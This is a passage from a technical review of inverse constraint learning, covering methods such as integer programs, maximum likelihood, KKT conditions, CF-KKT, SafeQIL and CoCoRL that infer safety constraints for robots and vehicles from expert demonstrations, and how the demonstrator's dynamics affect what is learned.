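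A long unsafe trajectory gives the learner little information, because any of its states could be the forbidden one. The learner therefore keeps most of the demonstration fixed and samples alternatives only for a short piece. If an unsafe trajectory differs from the demonstration in just one state, that state must be forbidden. This works directly when a trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, because lowering the cost of one piece then lowers the total.

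The constraint can also concern a feature of the state instead of its position. In one experiment, a robot had to cross hilly ground while avoiding slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner knew the slope at every point but not the limit, and it recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration. The error was largest in an experiment where people steered a simulated car around an obstacle, because some trajectories were probably labelled wrongly. Chou and colleagues treated any trajectory whose cost was at least 10 per cent lower than that of a person's trajectory as certainly unsafe, and gave trajectories closer to it in cost a lower probability of being unsafe.

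### How deep a certificate can reach

Chou and colleagues also prove that if the system moves at most Δx in each time step, the learner can certify a state as forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region.

To conclude that a particular state on an unsafe trajectory is forbidden, the learner must know that all the other states on the trajectory are safe. The preceding state is therefore outside the forbidden region, and it is at most Δx away. The edge of the region lies somewhere between the two, so the forbidden state is at most Δx from the edge.

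If a robot moves at most 0.1 m per step, the learner cannot certify states as forbidden if they lie more than 0.1 m inside the forbidden region's boundary. For a forbidden disc with a radius of 1 m, it can therefore certify at most 19 per cent of the area. With steps of 0.01 m, this limit falls to 2 per cent, and with continuous trajectories the learner can certify at most the edge.

A complete shell would still keep this robot out, because its steps are too short to jump across the shell. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, and the certified shell usually has gaps. In the ten-cell example with two forbidden cells, both are at the edge of the region, yet the learner can certify neither. Path length is a particularly uninformative cost along a long straight wall, since no shortcut there enters the forbidden region at just one state.

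Dividing continuous trajectories into grid cells lets the learner identify states deeper inside the forbidden region, but the learner may also mark safe cells as forbidden. Every marked cell is guaranteed to be forbidden if each cell is entirely safe or entirely forbidden and the learner checks at least one point in each cell that a trajectory crosses. Without the second condition, the marked cells are only guaranteed to lie within a wider version of the forbidden region. In an experiment with a simulated car, the learner marked some safe cells as forbidden.

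### Assuming a shape

A learner can identify forbidden states deeper inside the region if it knows something about the region's shape. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) describes the region by a few parameters θ, such as the positions of the sides of a box. The program searches for values of θ instead of a value for each cell. The learner certifies a state as forbidden if it is forbidden under every θ that fits the evidence, and as safe if it is allowed under every such θ. Otherwise, it marks the state as "unsure".

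For example, suppose the forbidden region is a rectangle aligned with the walls of a room. If the learner has certified as forbidden one point near the rectangle's lower left corner and another near its upper right corner, every aligned rectangle that contains both points also contains the centre. The learner can therefore certify the centre as forbidden, even if it is metres from the edge. The assumption about the shape supplies the evidence that the trajectories don't.

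This also makes larger problems manageable. Seven demonstrations were enough to recover almost exactly a six-dimensional constraint on the position and orientation of a robot arm's hand. Two demonstrations were enough to recover the limits on a simulated quadrotor's rotation speeds. Chou and colleagues chose the demonstrations to be informative, so more may be needed if they are chosen at random. The learner doesn't need equations for the dynamics if it has a simulator that shows where each sequence of actions leads.

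If the true region is more complicated than a single box, the learner can use a union of several. The certificates remain correct if it allows at least as many boxes as the region needs, but allowing too many leaves more states "unsure". If it allows too few, neither kind of certificate is reliable. The U-shaped region needs three boxes. After the second demonstration, the learner used two and marked too much as forbidden. The third demonstration forced it to add another box, and the error disappeared.

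The learner cannot determine from the data how many boxes are enough, because the demonstrations contain no evidence of an obstacle that never affected them. This matters more when certifying states as safe than when certifying them as forbidden. If the learner wrongly marks the gap between two obstacles as forbidden, the robot takes an unnecessary detour. But if the learner assumes there is only one obstacle and certifies the rest of the room as safe, the robot may drive into a second one. The earlier grid method avoids this error because it certifies as safe only the cells the expert visited.

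### Choosing the most likely constraint

Instead of certifying states, a learner can look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. Scobee and Sastry (2019) proposed this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert is more likely to choose trajectories with higher rewards but may choose any that the constraint allows. For a constraint C and an allowed trajectory ξ with reward r(ξ),

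P(ξ | C) = exp(r(ξ)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(ξ′)) over all trajectories ξ′ that C allows.

Forbidding a tempting trajectory that the expert never took makes Z smaller, and so raises the probability of every demonstration.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) note that searching all combinations of constraints is intractable. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, always choosing the one that raises the likelihood most.

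The ten-cell example shows a weakness of this approach. There are 16 routes from cell 1 to cell 5 that visit no cell twice. If the reward is minus the number of moves and nothing is forbidden, the expert's route along the top row has a probability of about 5.5 per cent. Forbidding cell 3, which is the correct answer, raises this to 25 per cent. But forbidding cell 2 instead raises it to 32 per cent, and then also forbidding cell 4 raises it to 100 per cent, because no other route remains. A greedy learner with only this demonstration would therefore forbid two safe cells and allow the forbidden one. The integer program would correctly report that the answer is still undetermined.

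As with the arbiter that never gave a double grant, a stricter rule can make the same runs more probable, so the learner needs a stopping rule, such as a minimum gain for each added constraint. More varied demonstrations also help. In the example, the expert's trip from cell 2 to cell 4 leaves cell 3 as the only possible explanation.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to larger problems in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They treat the inference as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy π that earns as much reward as the current constraint allows. The other chooses a constraint that the policy violates but the expert does not. If J_g(π) is the amount of violation of constraint g under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy, the second player tries to make

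J_g(π) − J_g(π_E)

as large as possible. The players take turns until the second can no longer find a constraint that separates the policy from the expert. With demonstrations of only one task, it could simply forbid everything the expert did not do. Demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint leave it less room.

This game can use neural networks for both the policy and the constraint, so it works with far more complicated systems than a grid. But each round requires more reinforcement learning, and the policy may violate the true constraint while it explores. The result also lacks certificates like those of the integer program.

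### Reading a limit from the expert's last step

The learner can also infer constraints without generating higher-reward trajectories. When an optimal trajectory stops short of a higher reward, a constraint must be blocking it, and the trajectory shows where. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a constrained optimum must normally satisfy, express this as equations.

For example, a robot wants to stop 5 m along a corridor, and its cost for stopping at x is (x − 5)². The unknown rule is x ≤ θ, or x − θ ≤ 0. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the strength of the constraint's push, the conditions are

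2(x − 5) + λ = 0 and λ(x − θ) = 0.

If the expert stops at x = 3, the first equation gives λ = 4. Since λ is not zero, the second gives θ = 3, so one safe demonstration reveals the exact limit. If the expert stops at x = 5, then λ = 0, and the demonstration shows only that θ is at least 5.

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) encodes these conditions for whole trajectories as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with both integer and real variables. The expert's trajectory only needs to be better than small variations of it. The program can also recover unknown parameters of the cost function along with the constraint. However, the conditions don't account for better routes farther away, which the sampling method would have used as evidence. They also involve derivatives of the dynamics, so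 the learner needs a differentiable model of the system.

### Counterfactual KKT

In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, presented a method that learns this model from the demonstrations. Counterfactual KKT, or CF-KKT, represents the constraint as a neural network ĝ, whose value should be at most 0 for allowed states and above 0 for forbidden ones. It works in four steps:

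1. Train a second network on the expert's recorded steps to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Adjust ĝ so that the expert's steps come close to satisfying the KKT conditions. The training also keeps ĝ at or below 0 on these steps and discourages values far below it.
3. Take short stretches of the demonstrations, change the expert's actions at random, and use the learned dynamics to predict what would have happened. Keep only the hypothetical runs that would have been more rewarding than the expert's own actions.
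4. Adjust ĝ so that its average value along each of these runs is above 0.

A short run may earn more at first but end in a bad position. CF-KKT therefore adds an estimate of the future reward from the final state before comparing the runs.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a hypothetical run that does better than the demonstration must break the constraint if the expert is globally optimal and both the dynamics and the estimate of future reward are exact. If the run obeyed the constraint, the expert could have done better by following it and then continuing safely.

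None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. The dynamics model is trained only on the expert's behaviour, yet it must predict the effects of very different actions. In the tests on simulated walking and running robots, each action value lay between −1 and 1, and the random changes had a standard deviation of 2, so about three in five of the changed values end up at one of the limits. Even so, between 92 and 100 per cent of the hypothetical runs that CF-KKT kept contained a truly forbidden state, depending on the task.

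The runs have to be long enough for a violation to develop. In one task, a robot called HalfCheetah must not go too far backward. None of the selected runs broke this rule at the first step, but 83 per cent had broken it by the 24th and final step.

### Violations in the CF-KKT experiments

The first experiments assumed that the constraint's form was known and only one number was missing. The learner used a mixed-integer program and a single expert trajectory. It recovered the squared radius of an obstacle exactly for a quadcopter (64) and approximately for a swimming robot (0.048 instead of 0.04). HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot, BlockedAnt, both had to stay at positions of −3 or higher. The learner estimated this limit as −2.98 for HalfCheetah but −2.05 for BlockedAnt. The BlockedAnt estimate would needlessly forbid almost a third of the permitted distance behind the origin.

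The full CF-KKT method did not assume a form for the constraint. In four simulated mazes, its map of forbidden areas had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns constraints from recorded data, and 0.38 for SMODICE, an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to produce a map. To make the results comparable, Zhang and colleagues marked the 15 per cent of positions with the highest scores as forbidden for every method. The overlap therefore shows how well each method ranks positions, but not whether it puts the boundary in the right place.

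They then used the learned maps to plan routes. Here is the percentage of time steps that the robot spent in a forbidden area:

| Maze | True map | SMODICE | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| Wide | 3.2 | 22.6 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| Disk | 0.0 | 18.1 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Zigzag | 6.0 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 9.3 |

The robot broke the rule in three mazes even with the true map because it cut corners while following its planned route. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the planner.

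The hardest tests used five simulated walking and running robots. The next table shows the average number of steps that broke the hidden rule in an episode of up to 1,000 steps:

| Task | Hidden rule | SMODICE | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | Limit on forward speed | 86.8 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| BlockedAnt | Limit on the rotation of four joints | 124.2 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| BlockedHopper | Limit on the angle of the foot | 82.9 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
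| HalfCheetah | Limit on backward position | 313.1 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker_ls | Limit on forward speed | 37.6 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT broke the rule less often than ICSDICE on every task. SMODICE broke it even less often on Walker_ls, but earned much less reward there. Results varied widely between the ten training runs, especially on HalfCheetah, where CF-KKT averaged 54.3 violations with a standard deviation of 48.9. IQ-Learn, which imitates the expert without learning a constraint, broke the rule only 6.3 times per episode on Ant_ls, but its reward collapsed.

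The phrase "without unsafe data" in the paper's title applies only to learning the constraint. CF-KKT learned it from 50,000 expert steps, while the other methods also used 200,000 steps from worse policies, some of which violated the constraint. But for tests with walking and running robots, Zhang and colleagues trained the final controllers on both sets of data, after removing steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. The experiments therefore do not show how well a controller performs if nobody has recorded unsafe behaviour.

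Both parts of the training were necessary. With only the hypothetical runs, ĝ ranked states well by risk but rejected every recorded step from the worse policies, including the safe steps. With only the KKT conditions, it accepted too much on four of the five tasks. Using both gave a more reasonable boundary. The method also relies heavily on the reward formula. Replacing the formula with a network trained only to predict rewards raised violations on BlockedAnt from 15.3 to 89.4 per episode.

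Unlike the integer program, CF-KKT cannot mark a state as uncertain. Its network gives every state a value, including states unlike anything in the demonstrations, and no theorem bounds the error.

### Learning a policy without recovering the constraint

SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros proposed in February 2026, uses Q-learning without trying to recover a constraint. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state. The learner has the expert's demonstrations and observes the task reward, but it receives no signal when it breaks the hidden constraint.

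SafeQIL uses a classifier to estimate how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. The learner receives the normal task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also discourages the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state from rising above the value at the most similar demonstrated state. This is meant to keep high rewards from drawing the learner into unfamiliar states, while still teaching it how to return to familiar ones. (The printed formula for the most similar state selects the one with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar, so it presumably means cosine distance.)

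Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations by people for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with VICRL, which learns a distribution over possible constraints, and with SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learner that ignores safety. The table shows the average safety cost per episode, with the task reward in brackets:

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
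| Reach a goal | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) | 49.2 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
| Drive in a circle | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 245.4 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30 to 93 per cent compared with SAC. VICRL had a lower safety cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but its reward was much worse on two of those three. People completed every task with no safety cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of them.

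The benefit of limiting the values in unfamiliar states is uncertain. In the goal task, removing this limit lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0, but the results varied more between training runs, of which there were only three.

These figures are weak evidence about whether SafeQIL is safer than CF-KKT, because the two papers use different tasks and measure safety differently. The methods also suit different situations. CF-KKT learns from recorded data but needs a differentiable reward function. It produces a constraint that a designer can inspect or use for another task. SafeQIL only needs to observe the rewards, but it has to try out actions in the environment and may violate the constraint while it learns. It produces a policy for the task it was trained on.

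CF-KKT looks for states that the expert had a reason to visit but avoided, whereas SafeQIL penalises states for not resembling the demonstrations. SafeQIL may therefore avoid a safe area that the expert never needed to enter.

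## Why an inferred constraint depends on the demonstrator's dynamics

An expert may avoid a state because it is forbidden, or because a forbidden state would be unavoidable from there. A careful driver of the braking car avoids (1,2), one cell from the wall at speed 2, although the car has not hit anything there. A learner given only safe runs cannot distinguish this state from the wall. Qadri and colleagues prove that a common form of inverse constraint learning therefore recovers the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure is unavoidable, instead of the failure set. Since the tube depends on the demonstrator's brakes, the learned constraint may be wrong for a car with different brakes.

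### Different constraints, same safe behaviour

Lemma 4.1 of the paper compares two experts who maximise the same performance measure P. One has to avoid the failure set F, and the other has to avoid the whole tube BRT(F):

maximise P(π) subject to J(π, 1[s ∈ F]) = 0

maximise P(π) subject to J(π, 1[s ∈ BRT(F)]) = 0

Here π is a policy, 1[s ∈ F] equals 1 for states in F and 0 otherwise, and J is the expected value of this indicator over the states that the policy visits. J = 0 means that the policy never enters F. According to the lemma, the two problems have the same solutions.

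A policy that enters the tube must eventually enter F, so a policy that never enters F never enters the tube. Conversely, F is part of the tube, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids F. Both problems therefore allow the same policies, whatever P measures.

The same argument works for every set between F and the tube. If the car can change its speed by only 1 per step, its tube contains four states outside F, namely (1,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3). Adding any subset of these to F gives 2⁴ = 16 possible failure sets. All of them allow the same runs, so more demonstrations with this car cannot narrow the choice.

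The phrase "bound to enter" relies on two assumptions. The first is that the runs last long enough for the failure to happen. If each recording stops as soon as the car is one cell from the wall, the fastest safe-looking run may end in (1,2), and a learner would conclude that this state is allowed. The second is that the disturbances are as bad as they can be. On the icy road, (4,3) belongs to the tube because the environment can put ice under the car. A driver who finds dry ground there will brake in time, and the demonstration will count as evidence that (4,3) is safe.

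### What the learner recovers

Theorem 4.2 shows which of the possible sets a learner ends up with. It concerns an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' game between a policy and a constraint, and a single round is enough:

1. The learner starts with a constraint that forbids nothing.
2. It finds the policy π₀ that maximises the reward plus an entropy term, which favours varied actions. Because of this term, π₀ visits every state with some probability.
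3. The expert's policy πᴱ maximises the same sum while avoiding F. By the lemma, it never enters the tube. The theorem takes it to visit every state outside the tube with some probability.
4. The learner trains a classifier to tell the states visited by π₀ from those visited by πᴱ.

If ρ(s) stands for how often a policy visits state s, the best possible classifier is

ĉ₁(s) = log( ρ_π₀(s) / ρ_πᴱ(s) ).

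For a state that π₀ visits four times as often as the expert, this gives log 4, or about 1.4. In the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the learner's is not, so the value is infinite. It is finite everywhere else. The learner treats states with an infinite value as forbidden, so the forbidden states are exactly BRT(F).

Full coverage in step 3 is a strong assumption. Suppose every demonstration begins with the car at rest at d = 7. The car would need a speed of at least 2 there to reach (4,3), so neither policy visits that state, even though it is outside the tube on dry ground. The formula then gives zero divided by zero. Human demonstrators leave out many more states, since few drivers try every safe combination of position and speed.

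Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee, but point out that using several tasks makes it easier. If the tasks share the same states, dynamics and constraint, the learner can combine the expert's visits across them, so a state counts as visited if the expert needed it for any task. Where coverage still falls short, the learner forbids safe states as well as those from which failure is inevitable.

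The theorem does not apply to every method of learning constraints. Under the conditions in the previous section, every state that Chou and colleagues certify as forbidden lies inside the true failure set. Their integer program predicts whole trajectories from known dynamics, and any trajectory through (1,2) that would score better than the expert's also hits the wall one step later. Forbidding the wall alone therefore always explains the expert's choice, so the program never certifies (1,2) as forbidden. The game instead forbids every state the expert never visited, which gives the largest of the sixteen sets.

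### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem with an imperfect learner by simulating a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model whose state is a position (x, y) and a heading θ. The car had to drive from various starting points to various goals without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. In the agile version of the car, the controller could adjust the forward speed and the turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction. In the less agile version, the limit was 0.7.

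Both cars had a nominal forward speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 along a diagonal. The agile car could reverse at 0.9, faster than the strongest push. The sluggish car could reverse at only 0.1, so if it was close to the obstacle and facing it, the disturbance could push it in before it could turn away.

The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the obstacle. They supplied about 200 demonstrations, from which the learner inferred a constraint for each car in five rounds of the game. Each constraint was a small neural network with outputs between −1 and 1, and Qadri and colleagues counted a state as forbidden if the network's output for it was above 0.6. For comparison, they computed the true tubes with a Hamilton-Jacobi solver on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points.

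The computed tube was larger for the sluggish car, and the learned constraints resembled the corresponding tubes. Qadri and colleagues attributed the errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They limited the tasks to about 200 because the learner must train a complete reinforcement-learning policy for every task in every round.

It is harder to say how closely the learned set matches the tube. The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), averaged over three random seeds, but only as bars in a chart, without printed values. The text presents these scores as support for the match with the tube, but according to the caption they compare the learned set with the true failure set. The discrepancy matters for the sluggish car, because a very good match with the failure set would count against the theorem. For the agile car, the tube and the failure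 set almost coincide, so its results cannot show which of them was learned. The experimental support therefore comes mainly from the visible resemblance between one learned set and one tube, and it is weaker than the proof.

Qadri and colleagues use the agile car to explain why earlier researchers could overlook the difference. Constraint-learning experiments commonly use agile systems, which can stop or turn away almost at once. Their tubes barely extend beyond the failure set, so the learner seems to recover the true constraint.

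### Moving the constraint to another car

The braking car shows what happens when the demonstrator and the user have different brakes. The table lists every state outside the failure set that is doomed for at least one car on dry ground:

| State (d,v) | Speed can change by 1 | Speed can change by 2 | Speed can change by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | doomed | safe | safe |
| (2,3) | doomed | safe | safe |
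| (3,3) | doomed | safe | safe |
| (1,3) | doomed | doomed | safe |

Suppose a learner infers a constraint from the car with weak brakes, which can change speed by 1, and a designer applies it to the car that can change speed by 2. The constraint forbids all four states, but only (1,3) is dangerous for the new car. Starting at rest at d = 7, the new car could safely reach d = 1 in three steps, with speeds 2, 3 and 1, but that route passes through (2,3), and every other three-step route also enters one of the four states. Under the constraint, the trip takes four steps, the same as with weak brakes. If the new car starts in (2,3), it violates the constraint before it moves, and the tool will report that no acceptable controller exists even though the car can stop in time.

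The reverse transfer, from stronger brakes to weaker ones, is dangerous. The constraint inferred from the strong-brake demonstrations forbids only (1,3) and the wall. Suppose the weak-brake car is at (3,2) and its controller checks only whether the next state is forbidden. The car may keep speed 2 and reach (1,2), which the constraint allows, and then it cannot avoid the wall.

Running the backward computation again prevents this. The designer treats the inherited list as the failure set and finds the states from which the weak-brake car cannot avoid it. The first pass adds (1,2) and (2,3), and the second adds (3,3). The result is exactly the weak-brake car's tube.

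The braking car contradicts one of the paper's claims. Qadri and colleagues distinguish three cases. Moving a constraint from a perfectly agile system to a less agile one causes no excess caution, because the learned constraint is then the failure set itself. Moving it to a more agile system makes the controller too cautious. They say the same of moving it from a moderately agile system to a less agile one, but this is false for the braking car. The general reason is that the stronger car's tube lies inside the weaker car's tube. A weak-brake car that can avoid the wall forever is therefore outside the stronger car's tube, so forbidding that tube does not make its controller more cautious.

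Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, prove a corresponding result for continuous systems. They wanted to save time when a vehicle's mass or the disturbances change by starting the backward computation from the old tube. If the old tube lies inside the new one, the computation converges to the exact answer. From any other starting set, the resulting tube may be too large but is never too small. In their examples, starting from the old tube was 1.6 times as fast as starting afresh.

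Their method can sometimes also shrink a tube that is too large. For the braking car, one pass would remove the three states that the stronger brakes make safe. But each pass uses the original failure set to keep the wall itself forbidden, and a designer who has only a learned tube does not know which part of it is the wall.

Even so, a constraint can be a better thing to transfer than a change to the reward. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that learned reward corrections may fail to keep a policy safe in a new environment, and that transferring the constraint instead can reduce this problem. Qadri and colleagues similarly compare a failure set to a reward, which describes the task, and its tube to a value function, which also includes what a particular system can achieve.

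For a controller that stays on the same system, the tube is more useful than the failure set. A controller given the tube can identify (3,3) as a mistake for the weak-brake car immediately, whereas one given only the wall has to look two steps ahead. Qadri and colleagues expect this to reduce the number of trials a learner needs. They also suggest using inverse constraint learning to compute tubes when the failure set is unknown. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) pursues a related use, since control barrier functions are another standard way to describe the states in which a controller can remain safe.

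### Can the failure set be recovered?

Qadri and colleagues propose two ways to remove the influence of the dynamics, but their paper tests neither.

One way to reduce this dependence is to collect demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that all of them forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too. For the braking car, intersecting the tubes of the two weaker versions removes (1,2), (2,3) and (3,3) from the forbidden set but leaves (1,3), from which neither version can avoid failure. Only the car that can stop from any speed in one step removes this state. Its tube already equals the failure set, so the other two cars contribute nothing.

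The same is true whenever the tubes are nested, since their intersection is then the tube of the most agile system. Different systems help more if they have different strengths. If one vehicle brakes well and another turns well, each may escape from states that the other cannot, and the intersection can be smaller than either tube.

Intersecting the learned constraints removes false alarms, such as a safe region marked as forbidden because one expert never visited it, but the intersection also misses any forbidden state that even one constraint misses. If ten constraints each have an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a particular forbidden state, the chance that the intersection misses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

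The other proposal is to learn the constraint over features that do not depend on the dynamics, such as the distance d for the braking car. A careful driver with weak brakes visits d = 1 at speed 0 or 1, so a constraint that can refer only to distance cannot forbid d = 1. With enough demonstrations, the learner forbids only d ≤ 0, which is the wall. The designer can then run the backward computation for any set of brakes.

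The Dubins car would allow a direct test of this idea. Its obstacle depends only on x and y, but its tube also depends on the heading. Even the sluggish car can drive forward at 1.3, so it can escape from any position outside the obstacle if it faces directly away. A learner that had full coverage but used only x and y should therefore recover the circle.

Encouragingly, Kim and colleagues report that their game recovered the true constraint on certain tasks when they restricted the form it could take. Chou and colleagues recovered a limit on terrain slope, which is also a constraint on a feature, but they did not transfer it to another vehicle, where it might not have been valid. The limit exists because the robot slips on steep ground. Although slope is a property of the terrain, the angle at which it becomes dangerous depends on the robot, and one with better tyres could climb a steeper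 slope.

Choosing the features also requires knowing in advance which variables the constraint depends on. If hitting the wall counted as failure only above speed 1, a constraint on distance alone could not express the rule. Qadri and colleagues add that the new system must be able to match the expert's behaviour as measured by the chosen features.

A learner that knows how the demonstrator avoids danger has more information for inferring the constraint. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider robots whose safety filters correct their actions, much as a shield does. An observing robot uses the structure of these filters to infer the constraints from the corrected actions. Nguyen and colleagues give conditions under which this is possible, prove that the inference converges, and test it in simulations and on four-legged robots. Human drivers have no filter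 of known structure, so the method does not apply directly to their demonstrations.

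## Limiting the controller to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

A learner that infers a constraint from the better options an expert passed up has to know what the expert wanted. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many combinations of a reward and a constraint fit the same demonstrations, so most researchers assume the reward is known and infer only the constraint. The assumption is still common in 2026. CF-KKT makes it in its main setting, and Zhang and colleagues cover the unknown-reward case only in an appendix.

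*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), which takes safe demonstrations from experts with different goals and limits the controller to behaviour that matches some mixture of them on average. This avoids the problem of locating the forbidden behaviour. The method requires neither the experts' rewards nor the number of constraints.

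### Costs, budgets and features

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state, a starting distribution and a reward. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₙ, each with a budget ξⱼ. A policy π is safe if it stays within every budget on average:

Jⱼ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξⱼ for every j.

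Here E is the average over runs, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less.

CoCoRL also needs *features*, a list of d measurements f(s,a), each between 0 and 1. For a car, one feature might be 1 whenever the car is tailgating and 0 otherwise. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of these measurements, averaged over runs:

f(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ].

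With γ = 0.9, a car that tailgates only at steps 0 and 2 of every run scores 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 on this feature.

The method assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, cⱼ = φⱼ·f. Then Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ·f(π), so the d numbers in f(π) determine all the costs of any policy π. The learner knows the features but not the weights φⱼ or the budgets.

### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

Suppose k experts follow safe policies π₁, …, πₖ, and a new policy π has feature expectations

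f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ), where the weights λᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1.

For any hidden constraint j, its cost is then

Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ·f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ Jⱼ(πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ ξⱼ = ξⱼ.

The argument works for every constraint at once, so the number of constraints can be unknown. The certified policies are those whose feature expectations lie in the *convex hull* of the experts' feature expectations, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

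The experts do not have to be optimal. If one of them drives badly but safely, the hull may be smaller than it could be, but every policy in it is still safe. By contrast, a learner that treats every route better than the expert's as forbidden can wrongly rule out safe routes when the expert is suboptimal.

The simplest way to carry out a mixture is to draw one expert at random before the run, with probabilities λᵢ, and follow that expert's policy to the end. Averaging the experts' action probabilities in each state can produce different behaviour. Suppose one driver approaches a fork in the left lane and takes the left exit, while another uses the right lane and the right exit. The second driver's policy also specifies an action for the left lane, which this driver never uses. If that action is to cut across to the right exit, a controller that chooses between the two policies afresh in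 every state, with equal probability, would cut across in a quarter of its runs, although neither driver ever does.

The controller may also behave in ways that no expert did, as long as its feature expectations lie in the hull. For a new task with a known reward, CoCoRL searches the hull for the policy with the highest reward. Liu and colleagues note that constraints of this kind are linear in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If there are finitely many states and actions, a linear program can find the occupancy measure and the weights λᵢ together.

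Another way is to compute the flat faces of the hull and use them as explicit constraints. CoCoRL does this with the Quickhull algorithm, which takes time of order N^⌊d/2⌋ for N points in d dimensions, according to *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). For 100 demonstrations, this is about 100 operations with two features but 10²⁰ with twenty. Chen and colleagues wanted to represent safe text by thousands of a language model's internal activations, which are too many for computing a hull to be feasible. They instead train a polytope, a region with a chosen number of flat faces, to separate examples that people have labelled safe from those labelled unsafe. Its test accuracy was about 91 per cent on two models and 84 per cent on a third. But this polytope is a classifier that needs unsafe examples and sometimes makes mistakes, so it does not have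 the hull's guarantee.

### Two demonstrations and a milder-looking policy

Suppose there are two features, and two experts have feature expectations (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.2). Their equal mixture is

½(0.2, 0.8) + ½(0.6, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.5),

so CoCoRL certifies any policy with these values. It does not certify (0.3, 0.3), although both numbers are lower than those of the mixture. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and where the first feature is 0.3, the second is 0.65 on that segment.

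Lower feature values are better only if the features measure something harmful. If they instead measure how thoroughly a robot inspects its path with a camera and with a laser, the hidden rule may require a minimum amount of inspection, for example 1.5f₁ + f₂ ≥ 1.1. Both experts meet this minimum exactly, since 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The policy at (0.3, 0.3) breaks the rule because it reaches only 0.75.

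The same construction works for every point outside the hull, because a straight line (or a plane, with more features) always separates such a point from a convex set. The hidden constraint could be that line, with all the experts on the permitted side. Assuming the experts are optimal doesn't rule this out, because the learner does not know their rewards. An expert's reward could be the same everywhere, which would make every safe policy optimal. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the hull is maximal, so no method can certify a larger set from the same evidence without further assumptions.

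A modest further assumption can be enough to establish that (0.3, 0.3) is safe. If the designer knows that raising a feature never lowers any cost, then (0.3, 0.3) costs no more than (0.4, 0.5), which is safe. A third safe demonstration at (0.3, 0.1) would also be enough, because (0.3, 0.3) would then be a mixture of the three experts with weights 3/11, 1/11 and 7/11.

| Feature expectations | Two demonstrations | Two demonstrations, costs never fall as features rise | Three demonstrations |
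|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | certified | certified | certified |
| (0.3, 0.3) | no | certified | certified |
| (0.2, 0.2) | no | certified | no |
| (0.5, 0.5) | no | no | no |

"No" means only that the evidence does not settle the matter. The policy may well be safe.

### Why inverse reinforcement learning can return an unsafe policy

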